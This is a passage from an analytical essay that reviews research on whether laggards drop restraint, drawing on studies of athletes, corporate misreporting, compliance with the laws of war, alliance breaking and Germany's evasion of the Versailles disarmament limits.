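Professional athletes compete for much more than £2. Their positions also often change during a contest, so researchers can compare the same athlete when ahead and when behind. In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, Genakos and Pagliero (2012) studied 3,763 weightlifters at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. Each lifter has six attempts and announces the weight before each one. A heavier weight scores more but is harder to lift, and a failed lift scores nothing, so the announced weight shows how much risk the athlete has chosen.

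Lifters took more risk when they were close behind the leader. Risk was highest in sixth place, where lifters attempted at least 1.8 kilograms more than when they were in first, or half the usual increase between rounds. A simpler estimation method puts the difference at about 0.9 kilograms. Risk fell further down the ranking, and lifters below seventeenth place took no more risk than the leader. This roughly fits Stafford and colleagues' prediction that only capable and hostile laggards gamble, although the study did not measure hostility.

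Prizes also mattered, since the largest increases in risk between neighbouring places were from first to second and from third to fourth, where a lifter drops out of the medals. Lifters also attempted about 1.2 kilograms more when the rival ahead was close and the one behind was far away, and about 1.2 kilograms less in the reverse case. A leader with someone just behind may therefore have good reason to play safe.

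Leaders chose less risk but were no less likely to fail. At the same weight, an athlete was about 10 percentage points more likely to succeed in sixth place than in first. An extra kilogram lowered the chance of success by only about 1.2 points, so the sixth-placed lifter's bolder choices had a small effect by comparison. Genakos and Pagliero attribute the leaders' failures to psychological pressure, and found that tiredness explained little of the difference. If organisations are like these athletes, their accident records could be a misleading guide to how much risk they chose to take.

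A close race can also make both sides take more risk. Gürtler, Struth and Thon (2022), in *Competition and Risk-Taking*, analysed 130 World Cup races in biathlon, which combines cross-country skiing with rifle shooting. Skiing fast just before the final round of shooting saves time but makes it harder to shoot straight. Going one standard deviation faster raised the expected number of misses by about 6 percent, and each miss meant an extra 150 metres of skiing. Athletes took this risk more often when rivals were close in front or behind. A survey of the athletes suggested that differences in risk tolerance did not explain the result.

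In the study's model, trailing competitors always work faster than they would without a prize, but this effect shrinks as the gap widens. Leaders may speed up or slow down. When the gap is small, narrowing it further makes both sides go faster. The biathlon results therefore give more support to the claim that close races are dangerous than to the claim that the danger comes from whoever is behind.

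In *Risk taking and investing in electoral competition*, Kräkel, Nieken and Przemeck had people play a simplified election campaign in the laboratory. One player chose a high-risk or low-risk strategy, and then both decided how much effort to put in, which cost the underdog more. Underdogs chose high risk more often the larger their disadvantage, whereas weightlifters became more cautious again once they were far behind. This is probably because the gamble could still win the election for a weak candidate, while one heavy lift will rarely take someone from twentieth place to a medal. Favourites usually played safe when a gamble would only have endangered their lead.

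A leader may still gamble if its gamble and the laggard's tend to succeed or fail together. In *Risk-taking tournaments*, Nieken and Sliwka (2010) used a model to show that risk-taking depends on the size of the lead and on how closely the results of the two players' gambles are related. People in their experiment mostly behaved as the model predicted. If the same event would decide both gambles, the leader can protect its lead by making the same bet as the laggard. An observer would then see both sides taking risks, although only the laggard had wanted to.

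Professional competitors do not always take more risks when they are behind. *Leading effect, risk taking and sabotage in two stage tournaments* describes a natural experiment with professional teams. It found no support for the theoretical prediction that teams trailing after the first stage would take more risk in the second because they had nothing to lose.

All these gambles were within the rules, so none involved dropping a restraint. A failed gamble helped the other competitors, whereas an accident with a dangerous technology could hurt them as well.

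### Companies that cheat in bad years and in good ones

Corporate misconduct is a closer comparison, because it involves organisations that break rules at other people's expense. It also shows why the meaning of "behind" matters. In *Incentives to Cheat*, Harris and Bromiley (2007) found that companies doing badly compared with others in their industry were more likely to misstate their finances. In an earlier version, *Financial Misrepresentation, Executive Compensation, and Firm Performance* (2005), they matched each of 435 companies that had announced corrections to irregular accounts between 1997 and mid-2002 with a company of similar size in the same industry. They measured performance by return on assets, which is profit as a share of what a company owns.

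The chance of misreporting rose sharply once a company was more than 20 percentage points below its industry's average. The worst performers had a predicted 45 percent chance over five years. By comparison, according to Claims Journal (2007), a company's chance of misreporting and being found out over five years was 9 percent. The five-year chance was also higher, at 21 percent, where stock options made up the largest share of the chief executive's pay.

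Companies that had just done unusually well were also at risk of misreporting. A return 40 percentage points higher than the year before raised the predicted five-year chance to more than 35 percent. Harris and Bromiley suggest that such companies had been partly lucky, could not repeat the result, and feared investors' reaction. Some of the improvement may also have been false, if the misreporting had begun earlier. This finding seems less secure than the one about poor performers, because Claims Journal's account of the published article lists only low performance within an industry and heavy use of stock options as the main factors.

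Mishina, Dykes and colleagues (2010), in *Why "good" firms do bad things*, found that large American manufacturers in the S&P 500 share index became more likely to act illegally when they exceeded either their own aspirations or outsiders' expectations. The effect of beating outsiders' expectations was stronger among prominent companies. Mishina and colleagues attribute the pattern to hubris and to loss aversion, the tendency to dislike a loss more than one values an equal gain.

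The two studies are compatible because a company can lead its industry and still fear falling short of last year's results. If leading AI developers react the same way, a larger lead may not make them more careful, since it also raises the standard investors or governments expect them to maintain.

Both studies rely on misconduct that was detected. According to Pacific Standard's *Moral Dilemma of ‘What Have You Done For Me Lately?’*, Mishina and colleagues found 469 illegal incidents between 1990 and 1999, and prominent companies committed 382 of them, or 81 percent. Newspapers were among the sources, however, and reporters probably watch famous companies more closely. In the accounting study, auditors and investors may scrutinize struggling companies more, which would exaggerate the link with poor performance. The study also counts honest mistakes, and Claims Journal reports that only about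 one in ten of the corrections involved fraud or other illegal practices.

Companies and governments also face different stakes. Managers who cheat risk dismissal or prison, and their company may go bankrupt, but courts and regulators can still enforce the rules on its competitors. A government that expects to lose a war may fear conquest, and no court can reliably restrain its enemy.

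## Whether weak or losing states broke wartime rules and alliance treaties more often

Statistical studies of war give only limited support to the idea that actors drop their restraints when they are behind. States that lost wars broke somewhat more rules, but weakness by itself made little difference. States whose victims could not retaliate in kind committed some of the most serious early violations.

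The most comprehensive study is by James Morrow, a political scientist at the University of Michigan. He examined the laws of war, the treaties, mostly agreed at The Hague and Geneva, that limit how states may fight. He presented his results as draft chapters in IILJ's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* (2009), a seminar series at New York University. His 2014 book, *Order within Anarchy*, reaches the same main conclusions about treaties and the timing of violations. The figures below on compliance, power and timing come from the draft, and some may have changed in the book.

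### How Morrow scored compliance

Morrow covered all wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. He split each war into pairs of opposing states (dyads) and scored each side's conduct separately in nine areas: aerial bombing, ceasefires, chemical and biological weapons, civilians, cultural property, conduct at sea, prisoners of war, declarations of war, and the wounded. For example, France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War is one case, and Germany's treatment of French prisoners is another.

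He and his assistants searched histories and news reports for violations and rated how serious and how frequent they were, each from 1 to 4. He then combined the two ratings into four levels. He had evidence on 947 cases, excluding declarations of war, which he analysed separately.

| Level of compliance | Meaning | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Full | No reported violations | 41% |
| High | Minor violations, or major ones that were rare | 32% |
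| Low | More frequent major violations, but the rule still had some effect | 21% |
| None | Many major violations, on a massive scale | 6% |

Evidence was thin for many obscure wars. When Morrow found no evidence of how one side treated prisoners, civilians or the wounded, he assumed that its soldiers had committed some violations against their orders, as happens even in well-disciplined armies. He dropped cases that needed this assumption for both sides. The main patterns stayed the same when he gave more weight to well-documented cases or removed every case that relied on an assumption. Each score is a judgement about a whole war, so it cannot show whether a state's conduct worsened as the war went on.

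*Modeling Minutia* (Morrow, 2009) measures each state's strength by averaging its shares of the world's population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, military spending and soldiers, then reducing the result for states fighting far from home. A side's relative power is its share of the two sides' combined strength. This measures overall weakness, not a lag in any one technology.

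Morrow recorded defeat separately from power, so he could ask whether weak states behaved worse even when they did not lose, and whether losing states behaved worse even when they were strong. He recorded defeat for each pair of opponents rather than for the war as a whole, so Russia counts as having lost to Germany in the First World War, although Germany later lost to Russia's former allies.

### What power and defeat had to do with it

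Relative power had little effect on compliance. Morrow compared sides holding about 23 percent of the combined power with sides holding about 77 percent. He found no visible difference between them when both states had ratified the relevant treaty, but otherwise the stronger side committed somewhat more violations. He is not entirely consistent about how far treaties remove this tendency, writing in one passage that joint ratification "effectively eliminates" it and in another that legal obligation reduces it without eliminating it.

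Defeat had a clearer effect. Losing states complied less than other states, and among the losers, the weaker ones committed more violations. States that were both weak and losing therefore had the worst record, as the desperate-loser idea would predict. But two other factors made more difference than losing the war. Compliance was about one full level lower on the treatment of civilians, the area with the worst compliance, than on chemical and biological weapons, the area with the best. If both sides had ratified the treaty, compliance was also about one level lower against an enemy that ignored the rules than against one that kept them.

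The link between defeat and violations is also hard to interpret because Morrow recorded who eventually lost, not who was losing when the violations took place. Germany's treatment of Soviet prisoners is an example. Chilton's *Gaming the Laws of War* quotes figures from Morrow's book showing that more than three million of them, or 57 percent, died in German camps, compared with about 4 percent of prisoners from the Western powers. The draft dates the first violations to 22 June 1941, the day Germany invaded and long before it was losing, but they count as violations by a losing side because Germany surrendered in 1945.

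Eventual defeat also cannot explain why Germany treated Western and Soviet prisoners so differently, since it lost on both fronts. Germany and the Western powers had ratified the relevant agreement on prisoners, but the Soviet Union had not. Chilton presents the difference in treatment as support for Morrow's view that treaties work through reciprocity. Nazi racial ideology is an obvious rival explanation.

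Violations may also help cause defeat. An army that kills its prisoners gives enemy soldiers a reason to fight to the end, and atrocities can bring new enemies into a war. If so, losing states would have worse records even if none of them broke a rule because it feared defeat.

The small overall effect of power could be the sum of larger effects that cancel out, and Morrow lists several possible ones. A much stronger state may keep the rules because it expects to win anyway, or break them to shock its enemy into surrendering quickly. Two equal states can deter each other by threatening to retaliate, but each also has more to gain from breaking the rules, since even a small advantage could decide the war. Strong states also have more opportunities to break the rules, because they are more likely to reach the other side's cities, civilians and soldiers.

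Aerial bombing shows how much opportunity matters. Morrow found sixteen cases in which one side largely kept a rule while the other broke it badly, and five of them concerned bombing. The sides with good records in those five were Ethiopia against Italy in the 1930s, Italy against the Western Allies in the Second World War, North Korea, North Vietnam, and Syria in 1982. All of them had some aircraft but little ability to bomb their enemy's cities, so their records reflect the limits of their air forces more than their willingness to show restraint.

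States never brought a treaty on aerial bombing into force, so Morrow judged conduct in this area against draft agreements. That was sensible for comparing weak and strong states, because counting only breaches of binding treaties would have left out the large bombing campaigns of the United States and its allies, which did great harm to civilians. Democracies that had not ratified a relevant treaty had the worst records of any group, and bombing accounted for about a third of the difference.

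Power mattered more before the fighting began. Morrow found that the stronger a state was compared with its target, the more willing it was to start a war. States that started wars were also much more likely to enter them without the declaration that the Hague Convention of 1907 requires. Among states that started wars, however, power did not significantly predict whether they issued a declaration before fighting. Strong states had more occasions to break this rule, but the evidence does not show that they were more likely to break it each time.

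### Enemies copied each other

The two sides in a war usually complied with the rules to a similar degree. Their compliance was at the same level in 580 of 1,066 cases and within one level in more than 90 percent. This resembles the laboratory race described earlier, in which people responded more to a rival's unsafe move than to their own position.

Enemies could have behaved alike without copying each other, because a long and bitter war could make both behave badly. If they did copy each other, it would be hard to tell how much each side's conduct affected the other's, because the influence would run both ways. Morrow dealt with this second problem by replacing the enemy's actual record with a prediction based on other factors. In all twelve versions of this analysis, worse behaviour by one side went with worse behaviour by the other. The dates of violations also suggest that enemies responded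 to each other. After one side first broke a rule, there was almost a five-in-six chance that the other would break it within five days.

A losing state with a bad record may therefore have been responding to its enemy's violations. Morrow's main analysis accounts for the enemy's conduct, and losing states still comply less. But only the order of events can show whether losing states abandon restraint first.

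### Did states break rules when they were about to lose?

Morrow's formal model predicts the opposite of what many people expect, which is that a state will keep the laws of war while it has hope and drop them when defeat is near. The model treats war as a series of battles, each of which moves the war one step toward total victory for the side that wins it. A state can break the rules to improve its chance of winning the next battle, but it also loses something by doing so.

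Let *V*(*k*) be the value to a state of being at step *k*, where a higher step is closer to its own victory and the whole prize is worth 1. Let *r* be the amount by which breaking the rules raises its chance of winning the battle, and *d* the cost. Morrow shows that breaking the rules pays if

*V*(*k* + 1) − *V*(*k* − 1) > *d*/*r*.

The left side is the value of winning the battle rather than losing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that using a banned weapon raises the chance of winning by 10 percentage points but does the state harm equal to 2 percent of the prize. The state should use the weapon whenever winning the battle rather than losing it is worth more than 20 percent of the prize. Winning may be worth much more than that to a state one battle away from victory. A state close to defeat would gain little from winning one battle because it would still have to win many more.

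The model predicts that if breaking a rule is worthwhile at the start of a war, a state will do it at once, since waiting wastes the advantage. It also predicts that if both sides keep a rule at first, the winning side is more likely to break it later.

These predictions depend on a losing state always having a tolerable way out. In the model, a state can surrender at any time, giving up the prize but avoiding further losses from the war. If surrender meant destruction, a state might fight on to the last step, where a single battle could decide whether it survived. Morrow similarly acknowledges that a leader who is unlikely to survive defeat has little reason to fear being held responsible for breaking a rule.

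The evidence supported the first prediction. Morrow estimated the daily risk that a state would break a rule for the first time. This risk was highest at the start of the war, fell by more than a third within ten days and by more than half within a month, and was about an eighth of its original level after a year. Late violations were still fairly common, because a small daily risk adds up. The estimated chance that a state had broken a given rule was about 15 percent after a month and over 40 percent after a year, although more than half of the wars ended before a year had passed.

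A falling risk does not prove that each state was most tempted at the beginning, because the average risk can fall even if no state's temptation changes. Some states may never have meant to keep a rule, while others would break it only in extreme circumstances. The first group would break it in the opening weeks and drop out of the calculation, which covers only states that have not yet broken the rule. The more careful states would remain, so the average would fall. An early first violation may also be much less serious than what the same state does later, when it is losing.

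Morrow therefore also looked for rules that had held for at least a year before one side broke them badly. He found only nine cases and classified each by how the war was going for the violator at the time.

| Violator and victim | War | Rule concerned | Violator's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, against Britain | First World War | Prisoners | Favoured |
| Germany, against Italy | First World War | Prisoners | Favoured |
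| Italy, against Austria-Hungary | First World War | Prisoners | Even |
| France, against Turkey | First World War | Prisoners | Even |
| North Vietnam, against South Vietnam, the United States and allies | Vietnam War | Civilians | Even |
| Cambodia, against Vietnam | Vietnamese-Cambodian War | Civilians | Even |
| Iran, against Iraq | Iran-Iraq War | Prisoners | Even |
| Iraq, against Iran | Iran-Iraq War | Chemical weapons | Unfavoured |
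| Serbia, against Austria-Hungary | First World War | Prisoners | Clearly losing |

Only two of the nine violators, Serbia and Iraq, were doing worse than their enemies, and only Serbia was close to defeat. In late 1915 its retreating army forced about 40,000 Austro-Hungarian prisoners to march with it across the Albanian mountains as winter approached, and many people on both sides died. Defeat caused this disaster, but the march hardly looks like a gamble to avoid defeat, since it did nothing to help Serbia win. Iraq better fits the idea that desperate losers break the rules, because it was trying to stop Iranian advances, but the fighting was still near the border and Iraq was not about to fall.

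The list doesn't support Morrow's second prediction either, as he accepts. Two violators were favoured, and none was clearly winning. Even those two cases may reflect opportunity. Germany first took large numbers of Italian prisoners at the Battle of Caporetto in 1917, so it had few earlier chances to mistreat them. Some dates are also doubtful. Morrow could document no North Vietnamese atrocity against civilians before December 1967, but he would be surprised if that was the first.

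Nine cases are too few to settle the question, and a list of violators cannot show how often states broke the rules. If most wars that last more than a year are close contests, one would expect about five of the violations to occur in even fighting.

### Early violators whose victims could not hit back

Morrow also studied states that broke a rule badly and early when his statistical model predicted they would probably keep it. He lists 17 such cases, though in one place he gives the number as 19. In at least 11 of them, he judged that breaking the rule favoured the violator even if the victim did the same in return.

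Italy bombed Ethiopian civilians in 1935, when Ethiopia had too few aircraft to retaliate. France interned 45,000 enemy civilians at the start of the First World War, when far fewer French citizens were living in Germany and Austria-Hungary. It also seized German merchant ships, knowing that the British navy had the German fleet trapped in harbour. Israel's air force bombed targets in Lebanon in 1982 and shot down 29 Syrian aircraft without losing one, after which Syria stopped flying there.

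In all these cases the violator had an advantage in the kind of fighting that the rule covered, which makes it more like a leader than a laggard. But a state that is behind in most things can still have such an advantage, and may then be the first to break the rule. Germany was much weaker than Britain at sea in 1939, yet unrestricted submarine warfare favoured it because Britain depended far more on merchant shipping.

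This evidence is suggestive, but Morrow himself judged with hindsight which side each violation favoured, and he did not do the same for states that kept the rule. The cases do show that a state can have strong reasons to abandon restraint early without being desperate.

### Costly stalemates and attacks on civilians

Alexander Downes's conclusion seems to contradict Morrow's. In *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (2006), Downes examined wars between states from 1816 to 2003 and found that states attacked civilians mainly because they were desperate or because they planned to conquer and annex territory. States seeking territory may kill or drive out civilians who could threaten their troops or rebel later, even while winning easily.

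Downes uses "desperation" to describe the pressure on governments in long wars of attrition, in which each side tries to wear the other down and both suffer heavy losses. As losses mount, governments become more anxious to win and to save their own soldiers' lives. Attacking civilians seems to offer a way to keep fighting with fewer losses and perhaps force the enemy to give up. A state can be desperate in this sense without being weak or being closer to defeat than its enemy.

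His main historical example, the British blockade of Germany in the First World War, shows the difference. The blockade was meant to starve Germany into submission. Britain was one of the strongest states in the world and had the most powerful navy, but its army was stuck in a war of attrition in France. It used its naval lead to try to break the stalemate on land.

This also explains how Morrow and Downes can both be right. In a stalemate, both sides may be desperate at once, so comparing winners with losers will miss the effect of desperation. A measure of how deadly the war was should detect it, and Morrow uses the number of battle deaths per 1,000 people in the prewar population. Compliance was worse in deadlier wars and among losing states, by about the same amount. The five late violations in even fighting also fit this explanation, though only two of them were against civilians. But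 in some wars, battle deaths are hard to tell apart from civilian deaths in bombing or counterinsurgency, so Morrow's measure may include some of the violations it is supposed to explain.

*Covenants Without the Sword* (Valentino, Huth and Croco, 2006) also supports the importance of attrition. It estimates how many civilians each side intentionally killed in wars between states from 1900 to 2003. States killed significantly more civilians if they were fighting wars of attrition or against guerrillas, if they had expansive aims, or if the war was long. Valentino and colleagues argue that states kill civilians when they think this will force an early surrender or damage the enemy's war production. A state that is ahead can have both motives.

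*Covenants without the Sword* (Valentino, Huth and Croco 2006) found no evidence that states that had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions killed fewer civilians than states that had not, even when both sides had signed. *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow 2007), by contrast, found that ratification made democracies more likely to comply, though not other states, and that reciprocity was stronger when both sides had ratified.

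Much of this disagreement may arise because the studies measure different acts. Morrow's results on treaties are averages across many rules, including those on poison gas and ceasefires, which governments and senior officers can control fairly closely. Compliance is worst on the treatment of civilians, because any armed soldier can break the rules and the victims can rarely retaliate. Treaties could therefore have a real effect on average but almost none on how civilians are treated. Morrow also separates the bombing of cities from other attacks on civilians, while a count of intentional civilian deaths can include both.

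Morrow's four-level scale gives two armies that both commit massive atrocities the same score, even if one kills ten times as many people, while a study that counts deaths would show a large difference between them. Strong states can usually kill more people than weak ones, so they may look worse when a study measures harm than when it measures how thoroughly they ignored a rule.

The two studies of civilian killing also treat weak states differently. Downes left out states that he judged unable to attack enemy civilians. Valentino and colleagues thought this judgement was too subjective, so they kept every state and adjusted for the balance of military strength. Leaving states out requires a difficult judgement about each one, but keeping them in may count a state as restrained when it had no means of attack. Most of the two studies' results still agree.

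None of this research directly tests what happens when a state's position suddenly gets worse. The desperation that Downes describes comes from the war's growing toll rather than from a change in who is ahead, and a war of attrition can last for years with neither side gaining much ground.

### Allies whose power had changed

Research on alliances comes closer to testing the effect of losing ground, because it measures how a state's power changed after it made its promise. In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Brett Ashley Leeds examined treaties from 1816 to 1944 and found that states kept their alliance commitments about 75 percent of the time when war came. Changes in a state's power or in how it made policy strongly predicted a broken promise.

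Major powers were more likely than other states to break their promises, and so were non-democracies. Leeds argues that both groups face milder consequences for doing so. This is evidence against the idea that weak states are generally less likely to keep agreements, and it fits the suggestion that strong states can better withstand the diplomatic consequences of breaking them. The pattern also partly reflects selection, since states that expect to need a way out may avoid making firm promises.

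*Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun, 2006) examined 304 two-state alliances formed between 1816 and 1989. Leeds and Savun argue that a state that becomes weaker is less useful to its ally and has more to fear from joining a war, while one that becomes stronger may no longer need the ally's help and may prefer to act freely. The results supported their prediction that an alliance is more likely to end early after a member gains or loses a lot of power.

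When one state in an alliance declines, its ally may decide that the alliance has become a burden and break it. The state that breaks an alliance is therefore not always the one whose power has changed.

Alliances can also end early without anyone breaking a promise. In Leeds and Savun's data, 34 percent ended in violation, but in another 25 percent the members agreed to replace the treaty with a new one. Leeds and Savun count both as early endings when they test the effect of a change in power, so their evidence shows that shifts in power put pressure on agreements, but that pressure may lead to renegotiation instead of violation. They also found that some treaty features make renegotiation easier, such as a fixed end date, after which the members must decide whether to continue.

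Breaking an alliance also differs from breaking a limit on weapons or conduct, because an ally usually breaks its promise by staying out of a war it had agreed to join. Staying out is often the safer choice, so a state that abandons its allies after its position weakens may be taking fewer risks than before.

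## German evasion of the Versailles limits and the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s

Breaking a limit on weapons is usually a bigger gamble than staying out of an ally's war, because rivals may attack before the new weapons are ready. Germany took that gamble after the First World War. The victors had disarmed it by treaty, and it secretly broke the limits for more than a decade before openly rejecting them in 1935. The victors also agreed to limit their own navies. Japan, which had accepted a smaller fleet than Britain or the United States, left those naval treaties at the end of 1936.

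### The limits and how Germany got round them

The Treaty of Versailles, which came into force in January 1920, cut the German army to 100,000 men, including no more than 4,000 officers, and banned tanks, heavy artillery, poison gas, submarines and military aircraft. It also abolished conscription and the general staff, the body of officers that planned for war. Soldiers had to serve for 12 years and officers for 25, so that the army could not build a large reserve by training new men every year. The navy kept 15,000 men and six old battleships.

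Germany did not help draft these terms and signed because it expected an invasion if it refused. Its delegates had offered to give up conscription if other countries did so within two years. The Allies replied that Germany must "consent unconditionally to disarm in advance of the Allied and Associated Powers", according to the U.S. State Department's *Chapter I.—Effectives and cadres of the German Army (Art. 159 to 163)*. They also called the German limits a first step towards general disarmament. Burns and Urquidi (1968), in *Disarmament in Perspective*, conclude that the Allies thereby accepted a moral, if not a legal, link between German disarmament and their own. No general limit on armies followed, and German officials cited this when they asked for looser terms.

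The German army evaded the treaty from the start. General Hans von Seeckt, its commander from 1920 to 1926, kept the general staff going under the name Truppenamt, or Troop Office. He also used the long terms of service to train the small army as future leaders of a much larger one. This complied with the letter of the treaty but defeated its purpose. For reserves, the army relied on paramilitary groups made up mostly of former soldiers. The government banned most of these groups in 1921 under Allied pressure, but the army then formed a secret force, the Black Reichswehr, of perhaps 50,000 to 80,000 men. The army dissolved this force in late 1923 after some of the men took part in a failed coup.

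German companies moved work banned in Germany to other countries or disguised it. Krupp, the country's main arms manufacturer, developed guns and tanks in Sweden and designed a family of tanks at home that it called tractors. German engineers designed submarines that shipyards built in the Netherlands, Spain, Finland and elsewhere. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, point out that much of this foreign work was probably legal, because the treaty did not forbid German firms to make weapons abroad. A count of violations would therefore leave out some of the most useful preparations for rearmament.

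Secret contacts between Germany and the Soviet Union, also an outcast after the war, began in 1921. The Soviets later gave Germany three sites where it could test weapons and train men out of the inspectors' sight.

| Site | Purpose | Years of operation | What Germany gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipetsk | Military aircraft | 1926–1933 | About 120 fighter pilots and 300 ground staff, plus aircraft tests |
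| Kama, near Kazan | Tanks | 1929–1933 | About 30 tank specialists, plus tests of new designs |
| Tomka, near Volsk | Poison gas | 1928–1931, or 1926–1933 in some accounts | Field trials of chemical weapons |

Koch and colleagues estimate that almost 1,000 people trained at Lipetsk, including mechanics and engineers. Few people in Germany knew about the work. Helm Speidel, an air officer who helped plan it and also served in Russia, belonged to a very limited circle of officers, according to the editor's preface to his *Reichswehr und Rote Armee* (1953).

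These efforts produced far more knowledge than weapons. In the spring of 1931 the German army had ten tanks, all still being tested. Its first full armament programme, adopted in 1928, aimed to equip an emergency army of only 16 divisions, when the treaty allowed ten.

Elected politicians increasingly took part. Several senior ministers had known of the evasions for years before the defence minister told the whole cabinet about the secret programmes in November 1926. A few weeks later the Social Democrat Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of government, denounced them in parliament, to little effect. In 1928 a democratic government led by another Social Democrat, Hermann Müller, approved the armament programme and paid for it from a secret fund.

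### What the inspectors found

The Allies sent three control commissions to Germany, one each for the army, the navy and aircraft. The treaty text in the U.S. State Department's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)* allowed their inspectors to go to "any point whatever in German territory" as often as they wished. The army commission, by far the most important, had 337 officers and about 700 other ranks. It counted weapons, supervised their destruction and inspected barracks and factories.

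These powers were limited. Burns and Urquidi note that the commissions could supervise only the clauses that set a deadline, which were about half of the military terms. Permanent bans, such as the one on importing arms, had no clear supervisor. Inspectors also could not punish violations. They had to report them to the Allied governments and ask for diplomatic pressure or sanctions.

German liaison officers were supposed to help the inspectors but often warned sites of upcoming visits. Sometimes a liaison officer failed to appear, which gave a barracks commander an excuse to refuse entry. French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, in 1923 because Germany was behind on its reparations, and inspections almost stopped. Some of the work would have been close to impossible even with full cooperation. The head of the commission's armaments branch observed that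 the machinery for making sporting rifles was practically the same as the machinery for making military ones.

Research in captured German documents suggests that Allied inspectors uncovered every significant violation between 1920 and 1922, although Burns and Urquidi note that treaty violators may not leave written evidence. Most of the violations in those years were missed deadlines. Koch and colleagues list important evasions that the Allies never discovered, but their clearest example, tanks disguised as tractors, dates from 1925 and later.

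In December 1924 the military commission reported that Germany had rebuilt the general staff, was recruiting and training volunteers, and held too much military equipment. Germany had also failed to reorganise its police or stop trading in arms. The Allies had hinted that they would withdraw their troops from the northern Rhineland in January 1925 if Germany disarmed satisfactorily. Because of the report, they kept the troops there for another year.

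In the Locarno Pact of October 1925, Germany promised to respect its western borders and keep its army out of the Rhineland, and the Allies began to treat it as a partner. They withdrew their military commission in January 1927 with most of the problems unsolved. The League of Nations could still order an investigation by majority vote, and had drawn up a scheme for doing so in 1924, according to the U.S. State Department's *Section V.—General articles (Art. 211 to 213)*, but it never carried one out.

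### Why discovery brought so little punishment

In 1920 and 1921, Britain and France jointly threatened to occupy more German territory, and Germany gave way and reduced its army to 100,000 men. But occupation was expensive, and the British government feared that it would bring down the German republic and open the way to a communist revolution. Many Britons also thought the treaty too harsh and worried that France would dominate Europe. France took violations more seriously, but after occupying the Ruhr it felt unable to act without Britain.

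The Allies had few other penalties available. Economic sanctions made little sense because the Allies were trying to revive the German economy so that it could pay reparations. Individual companies also had little to lose. Koch and colleagues give the example of the aircraft manufacturer Anthony Fokker, who smuggled the contents of a factory to the Netherlands. If the Allies had caught him, they would probably have seized the equipment, but they would almost certainly have seized it anyway if he had obeyed the treaty. An actor that has already lost nearly everything a rival can take is difficult to deter. Those who expect laggards to be reckless describe this same situation, but here the treaty itself had caused it.

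### Open rearmament after 1933

Adolf Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and kept rearmament secret for two more years while greatly expanding it. The German army had ten tanks in 1931, and Krupp was now to deliver 100 by March 1934 and another 650 a year later. The republic's last armament programme, adopted in 1932, was to cost 484 million marks over five years. By 1938 Hitler's government had issued about 12 billion marks in bills through a front company to hide its arms spending.

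In March 1935 Hitler announced an air force, conscription and an army of 36 divisions. The League condemned Germany but imposed no penalty. In June, Britain agreed that Germany could build a navy 35 percent as large as Britain's, including submarines. Britain made this agreement without France, and it in effect ended the naval limits of the Versailles treaty. Britain, the strongest naval power, had helped to remove the limits on a much weaker rival because it hoped that a looser limit would last longer.

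In March 1936 German troops marched into the Rhineland. Hitler was gambling, because the French army was much stronger. Germany had stopped hiding its weapons in 1935, but it was now hiding how few it had. Koch and colleagues report that historians agree a French or British attack would quickly have forced the Germans to withdraw. But both governments wanted to avoid war and had overestimated German strength.

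### Weakness, resentment, impunity and Hitler

Germany was a laggard in the 1920s and had a tiny army, but it also had one of the largest industrial economies in Europe, and little of its industry had suffered in the war. German officers said they needed paramilitary forces because they feared an attack by Poland, and some of that fear was genuine. Military weakness also explains why Germany cheated in secret, since it could not have resisted an Allied invasion. But the violations became much larger as Germany recovered, which suggests that weakness was not their main cause.

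Germans resented the treaty throughout the period. Almost every party considered it unjust, and many Germans did not accept that their army had been defeated, since no enemy had fought its way into the country. Koch and colleagues argue that governments are more likely to break agreements that others have forced on them. This is a good explanation of why successive German governments cheated, but not of the timing. The largest violations came after several concessions to Germany. The last Allied troops left the Rhineland in 1930, reparations ended in 1932, and in December of that year the other powers accepted in principle that Germany should have equal rights in armaments.

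Germany also broke agreements it had accepted freely. It proposed the treaty that became the Locarno Pact, then broke it by sending troops into the Rhineland. It negotiated the 1935 naval agreement on favourable terms and renounced it in April 1939. Resentment of imposed terms cannot explain either decision. An earlier government had signed the Locarno Pact, but Hitler's government made the naval agreement itself.

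Changes in the risk of punishment fit the timing of Germany's violations better. Germany complied when threatened in 1920 and 1921. After the inspectors left in 1927, it sped up its weapons research, and Krupp's secret design office moved back to the company's main site in Essen. In February 1935, a month before Hitler rejected the military limits, Britain and France offered to replace them. But a low risk of punishment only gives a state the opportunity to cheat, and a state content with its position would have had little reason to take it.

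The change of regime made the biggest difference to the scale of rearmament, which had grown only slowly between 1927 and 1933. Koch and colleagues doubt that a democratic government would have dared to reject the treaty so openly, or could have hidden its military weakness afterwards. But the evasion began before Hitler. The republic's 1932 programme called for an army of 21 divisions and 150 military aircraft by 1938, so a democratic Germany would probably have broken the limits too, though more slowly and perhaps after negotiation.

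The occupation of the Ruhr in 1923 offers a rough test of how a state responds to losing ground. Germany's position suddenly worsened, and its army responded by ordering 100 military aircraft from Fokker's company in the Netherlands. The need for somewhere to use them helped lead to the school at Lipetsk. This suggests that losing ground can speed up evasion, though Germany's evasion began before the occupation. The defence ministry had set up units to prepare for banned aircraft work as early as 1920, according to the Bundesarchiv's *Air Force testing sites (inventory)*.

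### Austria, Hungary and Bulgaria

The Allies imposed similar treaties on three of Germany's defeated partners. Austria, Hungary and Bulgaria had to give up conscription, tanks, gas and military aircraft, and could keep only a few patrol boats on the Danube. Austria could have 30,000 soldiers and Hungary 35,000, and Allied military advisers recommended 20,000 for Bulgaria. By the population figures the advisers used, that was about four soldiers for every thousand people, more than twice the German proportion. The advisers had argued that small countries with poor railways and hostile neighbours needed relatively more troops.

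The defeated states' neighbours faced no such limits. The Allied leaders had considered restricting the armies of Poland, Czechoslovakia, Romania, Yugoslavia and Greece as well. David Lloyd George, the British prime minister, called it "an outrage on decency, fair play and justice" to disarm the losers while these states built large armies. But Burns and Urquidi relate that the Allies gave up the idea when the five states' representatives objected that limits would violate their independence.

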